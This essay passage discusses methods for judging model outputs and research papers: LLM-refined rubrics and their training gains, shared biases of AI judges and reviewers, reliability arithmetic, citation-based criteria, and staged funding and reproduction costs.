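For model outputs, developers can try to write down what separates an excellent answer from a good one. In Zhang and colleagues' proposed method, a language model first writes a rubric from the prompt alone. It then compares two answers and uses their differences to add criteria to the rubric or sharpen existing ones. In the longer version, 16 answers from several strong models are scored with the rubric, the two highest-scoring ones become the next pair, and the process repeats.

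In one case, two answers tied on a question about a patient with serious symptoms. The model then added a criterion that the answer should say urgent imaging was needed to confirm the diagnosis, and only one answer did. A clinician could check that criterion and say whether it matters, which isn't possible with an unexplained difference of 0.01 in a reward model's score.

Refined rubrics matched the reference judge more often on strong answers and also worked better as training rewards. The table shows how often models trained with each rubric beat a fixed opponent, Qwen3-8B.

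| Rubric used in training | General prompts | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| One pair of good answers | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| One pair of great answers | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Four pairs of great answers | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Four diverse pairs of great answers | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

With about 1,000 test prompts, each general win rate has a standard error of roughly 1.5 percentage points. The overall rise from 31.3% to 39.7% is therefore well beyond what chance would explain, but the last step, from 38.7% to 39.7%, could be due to chance. The advantage of using diverse pairs is less certain than the advantage of refining the rubric at all.

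As in the earlier accuracy tests, GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results. If it favors a certain kind of thoroughness, its rubrics will train the model to produce it, and its judgments will then reward the model for it. Two benchmarks with criteria from human experts give better evidence. The health score rose from 0.300 to 0.351 and the finance score from 0.269 to 0.302, so at least some of the improvement was not specific to GPT-4.1's preferences.

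The method also requires the model to find a difference between two answers, even when they are equally good. The model may then write an accidental feature of one answer into the rubric. Training would reward that feature every time it appeared, turning random variation into a systematic error. A developer could reduce this risk by asking experts about each new criterion before using it.

Criteria can also be chosen by how well they predict later results. In *APRES*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used one language model to propose criteria and another to score papers on them, then kept the criteria that best predicted influential citations after a year. They report an average error below 2 citations for the best rubric and about 5 for human review scores. These numbers are hard to interpret. The papers averaged 2.07 citations, so always predicting zero would give an error of about 2.07,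 hardly worse than the rubric. Always predicting the average could not give an error above 4.14, yet they report 5.3 for that method. The figures may come from different citation counts or from an unusual test sample.

A model then rewrote papers to raise their scores on the rubric, without changing the experiments or results. In 287 of 364 cases, most of the human readers preferred the new version. Clearer writing is worth having, but a score that rises when the research stays the same at least partly measures presentation.

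### AI reviewers

Zhao and colleagues also repeated the NeurIPS consistency experiment with AI reviewers. A language model wrote reviews of the papers and then compared them in pairs, making 20,000 comparisons. A rating system developed for chess turned the results into a ranking, and the top quarter counted as accepted. AI committees usually disagreed on a smaller share of papers than the 23% to 26% in the two human experiments, especially when both committees used the same model or models from the same company. Agreement between OpenAI's models and Google's varied more, and for some pairs of models it was worse than chance.

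The AI reviewers had an advantage over the human reviewers because each of the roughly 2,700 papers in the test set was in about 15 AI comparisons, while a human committee had three or four reviews per paper. Averaging 15 human comparisons per paper would also have removed much of the random error.

More importantly, two runs of one model share its preferences. Suppose 34% of the variance in a model's verdicts reflects quality, 33% reflects fixed preferences unrelated to quality, and 33% changes from run to run. Two verdicts then correlate at 0.67. A developer who mistook this correlation for reliability and applied the Spearman-Brown formula would conclude that ten verdicts have a reliability of 0.95. The true figure is 0.48, and more runs could not raise it above 0.51, which is about the combined reliability of two independent reviewers who are each as reliable as a single run.

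Using several models helps only as far as their errors differ. Models from one company probably share training data and methods, so OpenAI's o1 and o3 may agree because they make the same errors, as two runs of o1 can. Human reviewers also have similar training and follow the same fashions, but a conference can at least choose them from different institutions and specialties.

Disagreement between unrelated models is more informative than a model's agreement with itself. If two judges' ratings are uncorrelated, at least one judge's ratings correlate with true quality at 0.71 or less, however consistent each judge is. So when two models agree no better than chance, at least one is a mediocre judge. The AI ratings did tend to match the conferences' decisions, with spotlights and orals concentrated at the top. This suggests the ratings have some validity, although the human decisions are themselves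 noisy and the models may share the reviewers' tastes.

### Waiting for results or testing the work

Later results, such as citations, depend less on the judges' opinions, but they usually arrive after the decision. ICML had to choose its 2023 papers before the conference opened in July, and even the short citation record that Su and colleagues used runs to November 2024. A conference can wait for such results when it gives an award to a ten-year-old paper, but not when it decides which new papers to accept.

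A funder can delay part of its decision by paying for projects in stages. A budget for ten complete projects could instead cover the first quarter of 20 projects and the remaining three quarters of the best six. The funder would choose those six after seeing real results, but would fund four fewer projects to completion. It would also tend to drop projects that start slowly, which probably include some of the most ambitious ones.

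Results can also show which ranking method to use next time, provided somebody also follows up the rejected work. Arbuzov and colleagues include a small version of this in their proposal. An automated check would reject a fifth of submissions before any person reads them, but a random 5% of the rejected papers would go on to the next stage anyway, so that the conference could see how many good ones it was losing.

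Testing the work directly is faster but takes a lot of labor. NeurIPS received 30,709 submissions in 2026, and Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that reviewing them took 184,000 hours. If reproducing a paper's main result takes one researcher a 40-hour week, testing every submission would take 1.2 million hours. Testing only the top 5%, from which the conference might choose its spotlights and orals, would take about 61,000 hours, a third of the time spent on reviewing. Zhao and colleagues suggest automating some of this work, such as checking that the code is available and the methods are complete.

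Some model outputs are very easy to test directly. A developer can run two programs on the same inputs and keep whichever gives correct answers faster, without asking a judge. Essays have no comparable test. Even in science, reproducing two results shows only that both are sound, and someone still has to decide which matters more.
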